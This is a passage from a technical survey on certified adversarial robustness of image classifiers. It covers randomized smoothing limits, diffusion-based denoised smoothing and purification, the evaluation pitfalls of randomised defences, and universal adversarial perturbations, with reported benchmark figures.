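Kumar and colleagues recommend noise that adapts to the input as a way forward. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove a limit that covers even this. They allow a completely different noise distribution at every input, and consider two-class problems in which the smoothing has two properties:

- **Robustness.** If a class gets at least ½ + s of the vote at one input, it gets at least half at every input within a distance ε, for every base classifier.
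- **Accuracy.** For any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier has vote shares at the two inputs that differ by at least t.

Without the second property, a designer could use noise so wide that the smoothed classifier gave the same answer everywhere, making it perfectly robust but useless. Yang and colleagues prove that if s is smaller than a fixed fraction of t, then for p above 2 the ℓp radius ε is at most a constant times d^(1/p − 1/2). For ℓ∞ this is again of order 1/√d. The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions and uses a classical result on how much such a map must distort distances. The theorem doesn't give values for its constants.

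This limit applies to any method that relies only on class probabilities under noise. The theorem is for two classes, but it also applies to existing certificates for larger problems, because they treat the top two classes separately. A method that made real use of having many classes might avoid the limit.

The accuracy condition that Yang and colleagues call very mild is demanding for the ℓ∞ norm. Two images that differ in a single pixel value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are at distance 1, so some classifier would have to tell them apart through the noise. Practical image classifiers don't need to do that, so noise that hides single pixels but preserves larger shapes could still be useful, even though it would fail the condition.

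The shape of the noise matters against ℓ1 attacks, whose size is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 with uniform noise, compared with 40% for an earlier method that used Laplace noise.

### What the theorems leave open

All three results are limits on certificates that must hold for every base classifier, so a particular smoothed network may still withstand ℓ∞ perturbations far larger than its certificate covers. Kumar and colleagues' proof uses a classifier that depends only on total brightness, and a network trained to recognise animals probably works very differently.

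Smoothing can also certify small ℓ∞ radii on small images. Blum and colleagues combined Gaussian smoothing at σ = 0.12 with a form of adversarial training and certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, with 78.8% accuracy on clean images. An earlier smoothed network reached 60.8%, and the five other methods in their comparison reached between 45.9% and 54.0%. But 2/255 is a quarter of the usual test limit and close to the largest radius this network could certify. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, the largest ℓ2 radius it can certify at σ = 0.12 is about 0.46, or 2.1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

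### Collecting more information about the classifier

The limits arise because the vote shares contain so little information, so one way around them is to measure more. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) compares the usual certificate with a perfect one, which gives the lowest vote share that an attack of a given size can actually produce.

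One analysis considers noise drawn uniformly from a ball around an image at the tip of a cone that contains the wrong class. If the cone is very thin, almost no noisy copies fall inside it, and no small attack can change that. The perfect certificate therefore guarantees the correct class nearly the whole vote. The usual certificate assumes the worst about every point that enters or leaves the noise ball when its centre moves. In high dimensions, even a small movement replaces nearly all of the ball's volume, so the share of the vote that this certificate guarantees falls towards zero.

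Ettedgui and colleagues tested whether real networks have this problem. Wherever the usual certificate is exact, slightly enlarging the noise ball must lower the correct class's share of the votes. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise, increasing the ball's radius by 0.05 raised that share for nearly half of the correctly classified images. This suggests that many certificates could be larger. However, if so small an increase barely affected the votes, sampling error could also produce a figure near one half.

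Their remedy is to keep one noise distribution for making predictions and use many others to probe the classifier during certification. The extra distributions don't affect accuracy because they aren't used for prediction. With enough small cubes of noise in a grid, the certificate comes as close as desired to the perfect one. But the number of cubes grows exponentially with dimension. Even two along each axis would mean more than 10⁹²⁴ cubes for CIFAR-10. Prior knowledge about the shape of the decision boundary can reduce the number drastically, but for a deep network someone would first have to establish that knowledge. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that obtains larger radii by computing many additional statistics of the base classifier, but it takes about 100 times as long.

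### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Blum and colleagues propose reducing the dimension before smoothing. For example, averaging each 7-by-7 block of an ImageNet photograph gives an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Averaging cannot increase the largest change in any pixel value, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 on the small image guarantees robustness to changes of up to 4.6/255 in each pixel value of the original. This is seven times the change guaranteed by a certificate of radius 1 on the full image. But the network has to recognise a thousand classes from the smaller images.

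Other projections work similarly. They keep a few directions, which are assumed to hold most of the information needed for classification, and discard the rest along with the noise in them. An attack within the kept directions loses none of its strength, so the gain comes from higher vote shares or from the stronger noise the classifier can tolerate. A network trained on noisy images may already have learned to do much of this averaging.

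Projected smoothing, which Pfrommer and colleagues introduced in 2023, increases the guaranteed volume of the certified region. But a region can gain enormous volume by extending along directions that the classifier ignores, even if the nearest misclassified input is no farther away.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, keep all the pixels but divide them between two smaller images. In every 2-by-2 block, the pixels on one diagonal go to the first image and those on the other diagonal to the second. A separate classifier votes on noisy copies of each image, and the method adds the two sets of vote shares. If the correct class gets shares p₁ and p₂, the certified ℓ2 radius is

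(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

To change the result, an attacker must perturb the two images by lengths that add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The overall perturbation is shortest when that total is divided equally, so when both shares equal p, the radius is √2 times what ordinary smoothing gives for a share of p. The method relies on neighbouring pixels being so similar that half of them are enough to recognise the picture.

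The table gives certified accuracy for networks trained with Gaussian noise, using the best noise setting that Xia and colleagues tried at each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, dual | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 83.4% | 67.0% | 70.6% |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 50.2% | 48.4% | 52.0% |
| 1.0 | 22.2% | 24.7% | 38.0% | 38.4% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 4.6% | 0% | 21.0% |

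The scores of zero for ordinary smoothing exaggerate its weakness, because the comparison only tested noise levels up to σ = 0.5, which is too low for the sampling procedure to certify a radius of 2.0. Cohen and colleagues reached 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at that radius with σ = 1.0.

Xia and colleagues' dual smoothing improves the ℓ2 radius by a constant factor but does not change the conversion to ℓ∞. With 99% of both votes, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 on ImageNet would take a σ of 1.85 instead of 2.6. They present the method as a remedy for an ℓ2 limit that falls as 1/√d, but that limit also grows with the total length of the noise. When σ is fixed for each pixel value, that length rises as √d, so the limit stays the same as d grows.

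### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Some systems reject noisy copies that are invalid or that the network classifies with low confidence, and count votes only among the rest. This can produce large majorities, but *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting them into the usual formula can give false certificates. If the filter rejects nine copies in ten and a class wins 90% of the rest, only 9% of all copies count as votes for that class. The class's share of accepted copies can change faster than Gaussian smoothing allows, because moving the image also changes how many copies the filter accepts.

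Their simplest counterexample has one input value and σ = 1. The filter accepts only noisy copies below −1, which belong to the first class, or above 1, which belong to the second. At an input of −0.1, the first class gets 57.6% of the accepted votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

Khilji and colleagues prove that the usual formula remains valid if the accepted set is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The set of images with every pixel value between 0 and 1 is one example. For any other fixed filter, a certificate is valid if the total includes the rejected copies. A third method gives larger radii but needs a proven limit on how widely the accepted copies spread.

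Filtering brought no gain in their tests. On 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing correctly certified 948 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.2. With a filter, the spread-based method certified 892 and the method that counts rejections certified 725. They also examined a released system that filtered by confidence and used the invalid calculation. It reported certificates at radius 0.5 for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, while a valid calculation for the same classifier gave 32% and smoothing without the filter gave 39%. In a sample of 128 images, they confirmed 12 whose labels changed within the claimed radius. Even in the convex case, the radius is the ordinary multiple of σ, so converting it to ℓ∞ still means dividing by √d.

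### Classes that lose ground

Certifying larger radii with Gaussian noise requires a larger σ, which reduces accuracy much more for some classes than for others. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trace this to the shapes of the classes' decision regions. Smoothing doesn't move a flat boundary, but if the boundary curves around a class, noisy copies of a point on it land outside that class's region more often than inside, so the region shrinks.

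Suppose a class occupies a ball of radius R. Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d, so once σ is well above R/√d, most noisy copies of even the central image land outside the ball. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that with two classes, the smoothed classifier's region for that class disappears when σ exceeds R√(2/d). All valid images fit in a ball of radius √d/2, so a class whose region stayed within that ball could have no certificates for σ above 0.71, whatever the dimension.

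A similar result holds for unbounded regions that fit inside a cone. With two classes, smoothing shrinks any such region if the cone is narrower than a half-space. With more classes, the cone must be narrower still, with an angle between its axis and its side of less than about 83° for CIFAR-10 or 75° for ImageNet.

Networks trained without noise show an extreme form of the effect. One CIFAR-10 network had between 78% and 96% accuracy on every class before smoothing. After smoothing at σ = 0.12, its median class accuracy was 15%. At σ = 0.5, its accuracy was 98% on one class and zero on at least three quarters of the classes, probably because it put nearly every noisy image in the same class.

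Noise augmentation helps a lot, but the gap between classes still widens as σ grows. The table gives averages over several CIFAR-10 networks, each smoothed with the same σ it was trained with. Misclassified images count as having a certified radius of zero.

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Average ℓ2 radius, all images | Average ℓ2 radius, correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
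| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5% | 53% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

As noise increases, the average radius for correctly classified images keeps rising, which can make strong noise look better than it is. The average over all images peaks at about 0.5, equivalent to an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.3/255. The σ of 0.75 needed for 8/255 falls between two table rows where the worst class scores 42% and 21%. Mohapatra and colleagues name cats as the worst class at σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.0.

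No class vanishes at σ = 1.0, which suggests that training on noise extends the regions well beyond the range of valid images, so the theorem about bounded regions does not describe these networks exactly. Extending the regions does not necessarily restore them, because noise augmentation trains the network to label individual noisy copies, and the best label for a noisy copy may be wrong for the clean image.

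Mohapatra and colleagues construct an example of this in which half the data belong to class 1 and sit at zero. Most of class 2 sits at −a, and the rest lies far away on the other side of zero. If the three groups hold 50%, 45% and 5% of the data, the boundary between the two large groups starts near the midpoint. As the training noise σ increases, the position of a noisy copy gives less information about which group it came from, so the best guess depends more on which group is larger. The boundary therefore moves towards −a in proportion to σ². Once σ exceeds about 2.2a, the boundary has passed −a, and the classifier mislabels 90% of class 2 even on inputs without noise. This is consistent with Pal and Sulam's later proof that training with noise need not help unless stronger assumptions are made about the data.

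Using more noisy copies of each image to estimate the training loss more accurately did not solve the problem either. Standard noise augmentation uses one copy per training step. With 10 copies, accuracy on the worst class rose from 67% to 76% at σ = 0.12, but only from 22% to 28% at σ = 1.0. With 50 copies, it fell from 46% to zero at σ = 0.5. Mohapatra and colleagues take this as evidence of a more fundamental fault in noise augmentation, though such a sudden drop could also mean that training went wrong. They recommend avoiding large values of σ and adapting the training noise to the geometry of the data.

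## Denoising noisy inputs with diffusion models

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) proposed putting a denoiser in front of an unmodified existing classifier instead of training the base classifier on noise. Later work replaced the custom-built denoisers with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise of many strengths.

Researchers use this sequence (add noise, remove it with a diffusion model, classify the result) in two ways. Denoised smoothing repeats it over many noisy copies and takes a vote, which gives a robustness certificate. Diffusion purification usually runs it once per image and relies on the first two steps to undo an attacker's perturbation, with no proof that they do. Later tests of purification found much lower robustness than first reported.

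### Matching the noise to a diffusion step

At each step of its schedule, a diffusion model trains on mixtures of a clean image x and Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation 1:

√α x + √(1 − α) ε.

The number α is close to 1 at the first step, where there is almost no noise, and close to 0 at the last. Smoothing leaves the image at full strength and uses x + σε. Multiplying this by √α turns it into the diffusion model's mixture if

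σ² = (1 − α)/α.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) find the step whose α satisfies this equation, rescale the noisy copy and run the model at that step. Their diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, which doubles all distances, so a σ of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1.0. The matching step has α = 0.5, where image and noise have equal weight. On the usual scale, σ = 0.25 gives α = 0.8 and σ = 1.0 gives α = 0.2.

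The diffusion model estimates the noise, and subtracting the estimate leaves an approximation of the clean image. An off-the-shelf classifier can usually label this image because it resembles the ones in its training data. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so we can treat the denoiser and the classifier together as a single base classifier.

Denoising with a pretrained diffusion model certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with no further training. *Denoised Smoothing* had reached 33% with custom denoisers, and the best earlier method of any kind had reached 57%. The diffusion model's training on a full range of noise levels probably explains part of the gain. On CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.5, Carlini and colleagues found that the classifier labelled 72.3% of images correctly when the denoiser was trained on the full range, compared with 60.1% when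 it was trained only on that noise level.

### Where the denoiser goes wrong

A diffusion model normally generates an image by removing noise in many small steps and adding a little back after each one. The results are sharp, but Carlini and colleagues found that the detail is often invented and may belong to a different class. Removing all the noise in one step gives a blurrier image that is more faithful to the original, and it requires running the model only once.

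A multi-step method that adds no fresh noise did better still, raising one classifier's accuracy on heavily noised CIFAR-10 images (σ = 1.0) from 35.8% to 53.8%. However, it runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, and a certificate requires at least 10,000 copies.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the error of one-step denoising explicitly. If the model's estimate of the noise ε is ε̂, the denoised image is

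x + σ(ε − ε̂).

Any error in the estimate is therefore multiplied by σ before it reaches the classifier. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ. The training data of a classifier trained on clean images doesn't contain the errors that remain after denoising.

Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifiers on randomly noised and denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead adjust each noise draw so that the denoised image raises the classifier's loss, then fine-tune the classifier on those images. This applies adversarial training to the noise and focuses fine-tuning on the denoiser's most damaging mistakes.

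### Certified accuracy by radius

The table compares certified accuracies. The 2019 column shows results for Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained networks. The 2022 column shows Carlini and colleagues' results, with fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 only. The last two columns come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who reran the 2022 method with fine-tuning on both datasets and then added their own training.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | No denoiser (2019) | Diffusion denoiser (2022) | Rerun (2025) | Adjusted noise (2025) |
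|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 65.5% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 32% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 35.5% | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 68% | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 59% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 29% | 38.1% | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 39% | 40% |
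| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 22% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their results as the state of the art, but they tested only 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, so the sampling error is about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to five on ImageNet. Their rerun scored 42.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, well above the original 35.5%, even though it used a smaller classifier. Something else must differ between the two evaluations, so the fairest comparison is between the last two columns. Adjusting the noise added up to 6 points on CIFAR-10 and between 1 and 7 on ImageNet.

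The small-radius results on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on the classifier. Carlini and colleagues used a large vision transformer pretrained on millions of other images, and it still scores almost ten points higher than the 2025 network at radius 0.25.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

Published tables like this one report the result for the best σ at each radius, so a column may describe several different classifiers. Someone deploying a smoothed classifier has to choose one σ. In Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet tests, σ = 0.25 gave the 71.1% at radius 0.5 but certified nothing at radius 1.0. The 29.5% at radius 2.0 needed σ = 1.0, which certified only 50.0% at radius 0.5.

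Letting σ vary between images could make it easier to choose, since some images tolerate more noise than others. But the smoothing theorem compares the vote at an image with the vote at a perturbed copy under the same σ, so the certificate no longer applies if the perturbation also changes σ.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove that the certificate stays valid as long as σ is constant within the certified region. (Xia and colleagues' image-splitting method has the same name but works differently.) One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, and its certified radius is how far the image can move before that choice might change. A second smoothed classifier then uses that σ to predict the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and each certificate gets half of the permitted failure probability. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took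 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

An earlier method, *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023), uses the largest σ that gives any certificate, even when a smaller σ would give a larger radius. These are the ImageNet results that Sun and colleagues report:

| ℓ2 radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Multi-scale | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
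| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

At radii from 0.5 to 1.5, Sun and colleagues' method certifies more images than the multi-scale one, but a classifier with a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies more than either, even though only the two adaptive methods were fine-tuned. The fixed classifier certifies no images at radius 2.0 because sampling 10,000 noisy copies limits its certified radius to about 1.6 at that σ. The advantage of the adaptive methods is that one system certifies some images at every radius. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 49.5% of images at radius 0.5 and Sun and colleagues' method certified 45.3%. At radius 2.0, the fixed classifier certified none and their method certified 6.7%.

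Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, adapt the denoising itself. They start from pure noise and, over 20 steps, pull the developing picture slightly towards the input. Each pull uses a noisy look at the input, and these looks add up. Looks with noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on reveal as much as a single look with noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

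The method stops using the input before the total exceeds the limit for the chosen σ, so the usual certificate applies. On 250 ImageNet images at σ = 1.5, it reached 46.8% certified accuracy at radius zero, compared with 38.4% for Carlini and colleagues' method. At σ = 1.0 it scored slightly lower than theirs, 60.4% against 62.0%. An existing multi-step method that, like this one, used five votes per noisy sample scored 45.6% at σ = 1.5, so the guidance may have contributed very little.

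### Purification without a certificate

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) adds a modest amount of noise to an image, removes it over many steps with fresh noise at each one, and classifies the result. The paper proves that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images. But too much noise erases what the image shows, so the amount has to be a compromise. The theorem applies to whole distributions and does not guarantee that any particular attacked image will be classified correctly.

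Their main result on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, with 89.0% clean accuracy. They ran AutoAttack on 512 images and averaged its gradients over 20 random runs. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in their comparison reached 65.2% robust accuracy. Purification also did not require retraining the classifier or assuming a particular type of attack.

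Two details gave reason for caution. Nie and colleagues approximated the gradients because computing them exactly through the long denoising process would have taken too much memory. When they made the denoising steps deterministic, robust accuracy fell to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They took this to mean that randomness protects the classifier, but it could also mean that randomness had kept this attack from finding a weakness that was still there.

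Later evaluations support the second reading. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite three for CIFAR-10. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used full gradients and measured robust accuracy at about 46.84%. Li and colleagues found 45.83%. Yiming Liu and colleagues found 16.8% when they used the same random draws for the attack and the test.

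In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found a way to compute exact gradients within ordinary memory limits. They tested Nie and colleagues' purifier, with its randomness left on, using 510 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. The table shows robust accuracy when the defence purifies each image once and when it averages 50 purifications.

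| Test | Original result | One purification | 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 70.6% | 45.7% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 78.6% | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 40.9% | 24% | 22% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 44.4% | 33% | 34% |

A related purifier that uses a discrete diffusion model did worse on CIFAR-10, scoring 35.3% with 50 purifications under the ℓ∞ limit. These ℓ∞ scores are below the 44.0% of the earliest adversarially trained network on RobustBench, and far below the 73.7% of the top entry. The ℓ2 result held up much better, probably because the ℓ2 test limits perturbations to a length of 0.5, less than a third of the maximum length in the ℓ∞ test.

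### Why random defences score too high

An attack on a randomised defence computes each gradient under one random draw, but the defence is tested under another. For a purifier on CIFAR-10, Liu and Wei found that perturbations computed under two different draws had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, while two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

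The standard remedy is to average gradients over many draws. This raised the attack's cosine similarity with the best perturbation for a given draw to only 0.17. If the defence responds roughly linearly, the attack has about 17% of the effect of that best perturbation. The test then measures something between worst-case robustness and tolerance of random noise. The defence still has a sensitive direction, but it changes from draw to draw, so the attack mostly misses it.

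Testing each image too few times adds a separate error, because a single purification may get a borderline image right by luck. When Du and colleagues ran the same test three times on the same 60 images, robust accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%. With 50 purifications per image, the range narrowed to 55–58%.

Chance can also make an attack look stronger than it is. An earlier evaluation of Nie and colleagues' purifier reported 46.88% robust accuracy. Du and colleagues reclassified that attack's perturbed images with 50 purifications each, and robust accuracy rose to 61.57%. They warn that stopping at the first random misclassification counts some images as broken even though the defence would usually classify them correctly.

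### Attackers who can retry

For some attackers, though, one misclassification is enough. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. If the defence labels it correctly with probability p and uses fresh randomness each time, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. With a 5% failure rate per query, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, after ten tries and 92% after 50. A deterministic defence gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image gains nothing.

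This calculation applies to a single image. If an average failure rate of 5% comes from one image in twenty that always fails and nineteen that never do, retrying doesn't help. Retrying helps only with images whose labels vary between queries.

Lucas and colleagues found such images even under smoothing. On CIFAR-10, with 100 noisy copies per vote, repeated tries made the version with fresh noise less accurate than one that reused the same noise. Their votes always returned the most common class, whereas Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains when a vote is close. At the usual setting, each query to that procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a class other than the ideal vote's. Ten tries then succeed at most 1% of the time, but a thousand could succeed up to 63% of the time, so a system that allows many queries needs a stricter setting.

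### What remains when the randomness is fixed

Defenders can reply that the protection comes mainly from the denoising or the vote rather than from randomness. Lucas and colleagues' own results support this. Smoothing with fixed noise was as robust to their attack as smoothing with fresh noise once each vote used about five copies. Purification kept 88% robust accuracy with random noise, 83% when alternating between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with one fixed pattern.

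The purification figures are probably too high, because the random version kept 88% accuracy under the attack but only 70.64% in Nie and colleagues' own test. The jump from 67% to 83% is also suspicious, because a second noise pattern hardly changes the denoiser but makes the attack's gradients inconsistent.

Liu and Wei fixed the random draws used for noising and denoising, and gave the attack the same draws as the test. Robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet at 4/255. The ImageNet attack used approximate gradients, so the true figure there may be lower. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores about 0% in such a test, so purification does provide some protection.

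That protection comes from shrinking the perturbation, not from restoring the original picture. On CIFAR-10, attacked images started at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.1 from the clean ones and were about 3.6 away after purification. But with the randomness fixed, purification moved all the slightly perturbed versions of an image to nearly the same place, reducing the distances between them to about a quarter of their original size. The classifier then faces a much smaller perturbation of a slightly different picture. Running more diffusion steps adds more noise, which shrinks perturbations further. The share of images that survived the attack rose from 0.1% with 10 steps to 35.3% with 150.

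Defenders can fairly object that the fixed-randomness test gives the attacker random numbers that a real system could keep secret. Against fresh noise, one perturbation has to work for many draws, which is at least as hard as beating a single known draw. The 23.7% accuracy is therefore a pessimistic estimate for a single query, and the 59.3% that Liu and Wei measured with averaged gradients is an optimistic one. An attacker who can retry may push accuracy below either figure.

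Smoothing cannot easily be made deterministic, because its certificate requires noise that the attacker cannot predict. However, it averages over enough noisy copies that individual draws matter little. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5. This is not far below the 70.0% accuracy that remained under Du and colleagues' attack when each image was purified once. Sun and colleagues certified only 8.8% at a radius of 1.75, which is roughly the ℓ2 radius needed to cover the usual ℓ∞ limit.

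## Evidence on which input directions remain sensitive

Noise augmentation, smoothing and purification all leave a network more sensitive in some input directions than in others. Reducing that sensitivity directly requires knowing how many sensitive directions there are, whether different images share them, and whether the network can distinguish the classes without them.

With ten classes, the label depends only on the nine independent gaps between scores, so for small steps from a single image, all first-order effects on the label come from at most nine perpendicular input directions. This seems to favour Sutton and colleagues, who inferred from their noise tests that the decision boundary is close in only a few directions, over Paiton and colleagues, who found it close in many.

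But a single flat boundary can fit both descriptions, because it can be close in many perpendicular directions even when the classifier responds to only one. If the boundary is 0.2 away from the image, one can pick 75 mutually perpendicular directions that all lean equally towards it. Each reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.2 × √75, or about 1.73, which is just within the ℓ2 limit of 1.74 in the usual CIFAR-10 test.

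### Perturbations that work on most images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single perturbation can change a network's label for most images, so the sensitive directions of different images overlap a great deal. The paper's algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that would do so, then brings the total back within the size limit.

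"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet training images to compute a single perturbation for each of six networks, then tested it on 50,000 new images. With no pixel value changed by more than 10 of its 255 steps, the perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the predicted labels, depending on the network. The one computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 7.8 (for pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1) changed 85.6% of the labels, compared with about 10% for random perturbations of the same norm.

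To measure the shared structure, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the smallest perturbation that reached the decision boundary for each of many images, then computed the singular values of the matrix of these directions. The singular values fell much faster than they would for random directions, so a small subspace accounts for much of the variation. A random perturbation from the span of the top 100 singular vectors, less than 0.1% of the input dimensions, changed the labels of about 38% of images not used in the calculation.

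The "few" sensitive directions therefore number something like a hundred. Five universal perturbations, computed from the same images in different orders, had pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.1. Two random vectors in a 100-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about that size, so the perturbations could still share a subspace.

Sensitivity to universal perturbations is hard to train away. After a network was fine-tuned for five epochs on images altered with ten such perturbations, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of its labels, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning.

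A follow-up, *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), connects the effect to curvature. In a shared low-dimensional subspace, the decision boundary bends around most images, so even steps that deviate from the shortest route soon reach it. Universal perturbations lie along strongly curved directions, although the algorithm does not search for curvature. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), describes another method, which uses singular vectors of the Jacobians of a network's internal features as universal perturbations and needs only a small number of images.

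### Useful directions that are also vulnerable

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) asked what networks use these directions for. For each class, they moved images of other classes to that class's boundary and computed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the gap between the two competing scores at that point. They averaged the Hessians over many images and took the eigenvectors of the average. Each eigenvector is an input direction, and its eigenvalue gives the boundary's average curvature along it.

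The sign of the curvature along a direction predicted how moving images along it would affect their classification. On four combinations of network and dataset, moving images further along the most positively curved direction, either forwards or backwards, put more of them in the chosen class. Moving images along negatively curved directions took them out of the class, and moving them along flat directions barely affected the scores. In one CIFAR-10 example, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to an image of a deer made the network classify it as a frog, although the stripes look nothing like a frog to a person.

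Jetley and colleagues then compared accuracy and vulnerability within the subspaces that these directions span, and found that the two were closely linked in several architectures. They conclude that a network loses accuracy if it stops responding to these directions. Consistent with this, an earlier defence that suppressed the internal features that attacks changed most increased robustness but reduced accuracy.

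A classifier has to respond to whatever distinguishes the classes, so some of its sensitive directions must also be ones that separate them. In the toy network with cat and dog scores, the most sensitive direction was also the one that decided between cat and dog. The experiments show that ordinary networks rely on fragile patterns such as the stripes, but not that every accurate classifier has to. The networks had no adversarial training, and the method used an attack to find its boundary points, which favours fragile directions.

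### Concentrating sensitivity in fewer directions

If sensitivity lay in fewer directions, an attacker would have fewer to choose from, but the network could still be easier to attack. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, study networks that are easy to compress because a few neurons or singular values dominate each layer's weight matrix. Suppose a layer has h singular values, and the largest k of them make up all but a fraction ε of their sum. If F is the matrix's Frobenius norm, they prove that its spectral norm is at least

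F √((1 − hε²)/k).

If a layer has 400 equal singular values and Frobenius norm F, its spectral norm is F/20. If only four of the singular values are nonzero and F is unchanged, the spectral norm is at least F/2, or ten times as large. The average effect of random noise on the layer's output depends only on F, so it is the same in both cases. Concentrating a layer's sensitivity in a few input directions can therefore make the layer much easier to attack without making it more sensitive to random noise on average.

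To test this, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 400 units and penalised the sum of the singular values, which concentrates them. On MNIST, they held F fixed, and robust accuracy fell sharply as the penalty grew. On CIFAR-10, they computed the cosine between each adversarial perturbation and each of the weight matrix's top 20 right singular vectors, for 100 images. Attacks on the unpenalised network used all 20 directions, whereas attacks on the penalised network concentrated on a few. In one case, an attack with access to the gradients lined up with the top singular vector within six steps. An attack that could only query the network's scores took about 200 steps to find the vulnerable directions.

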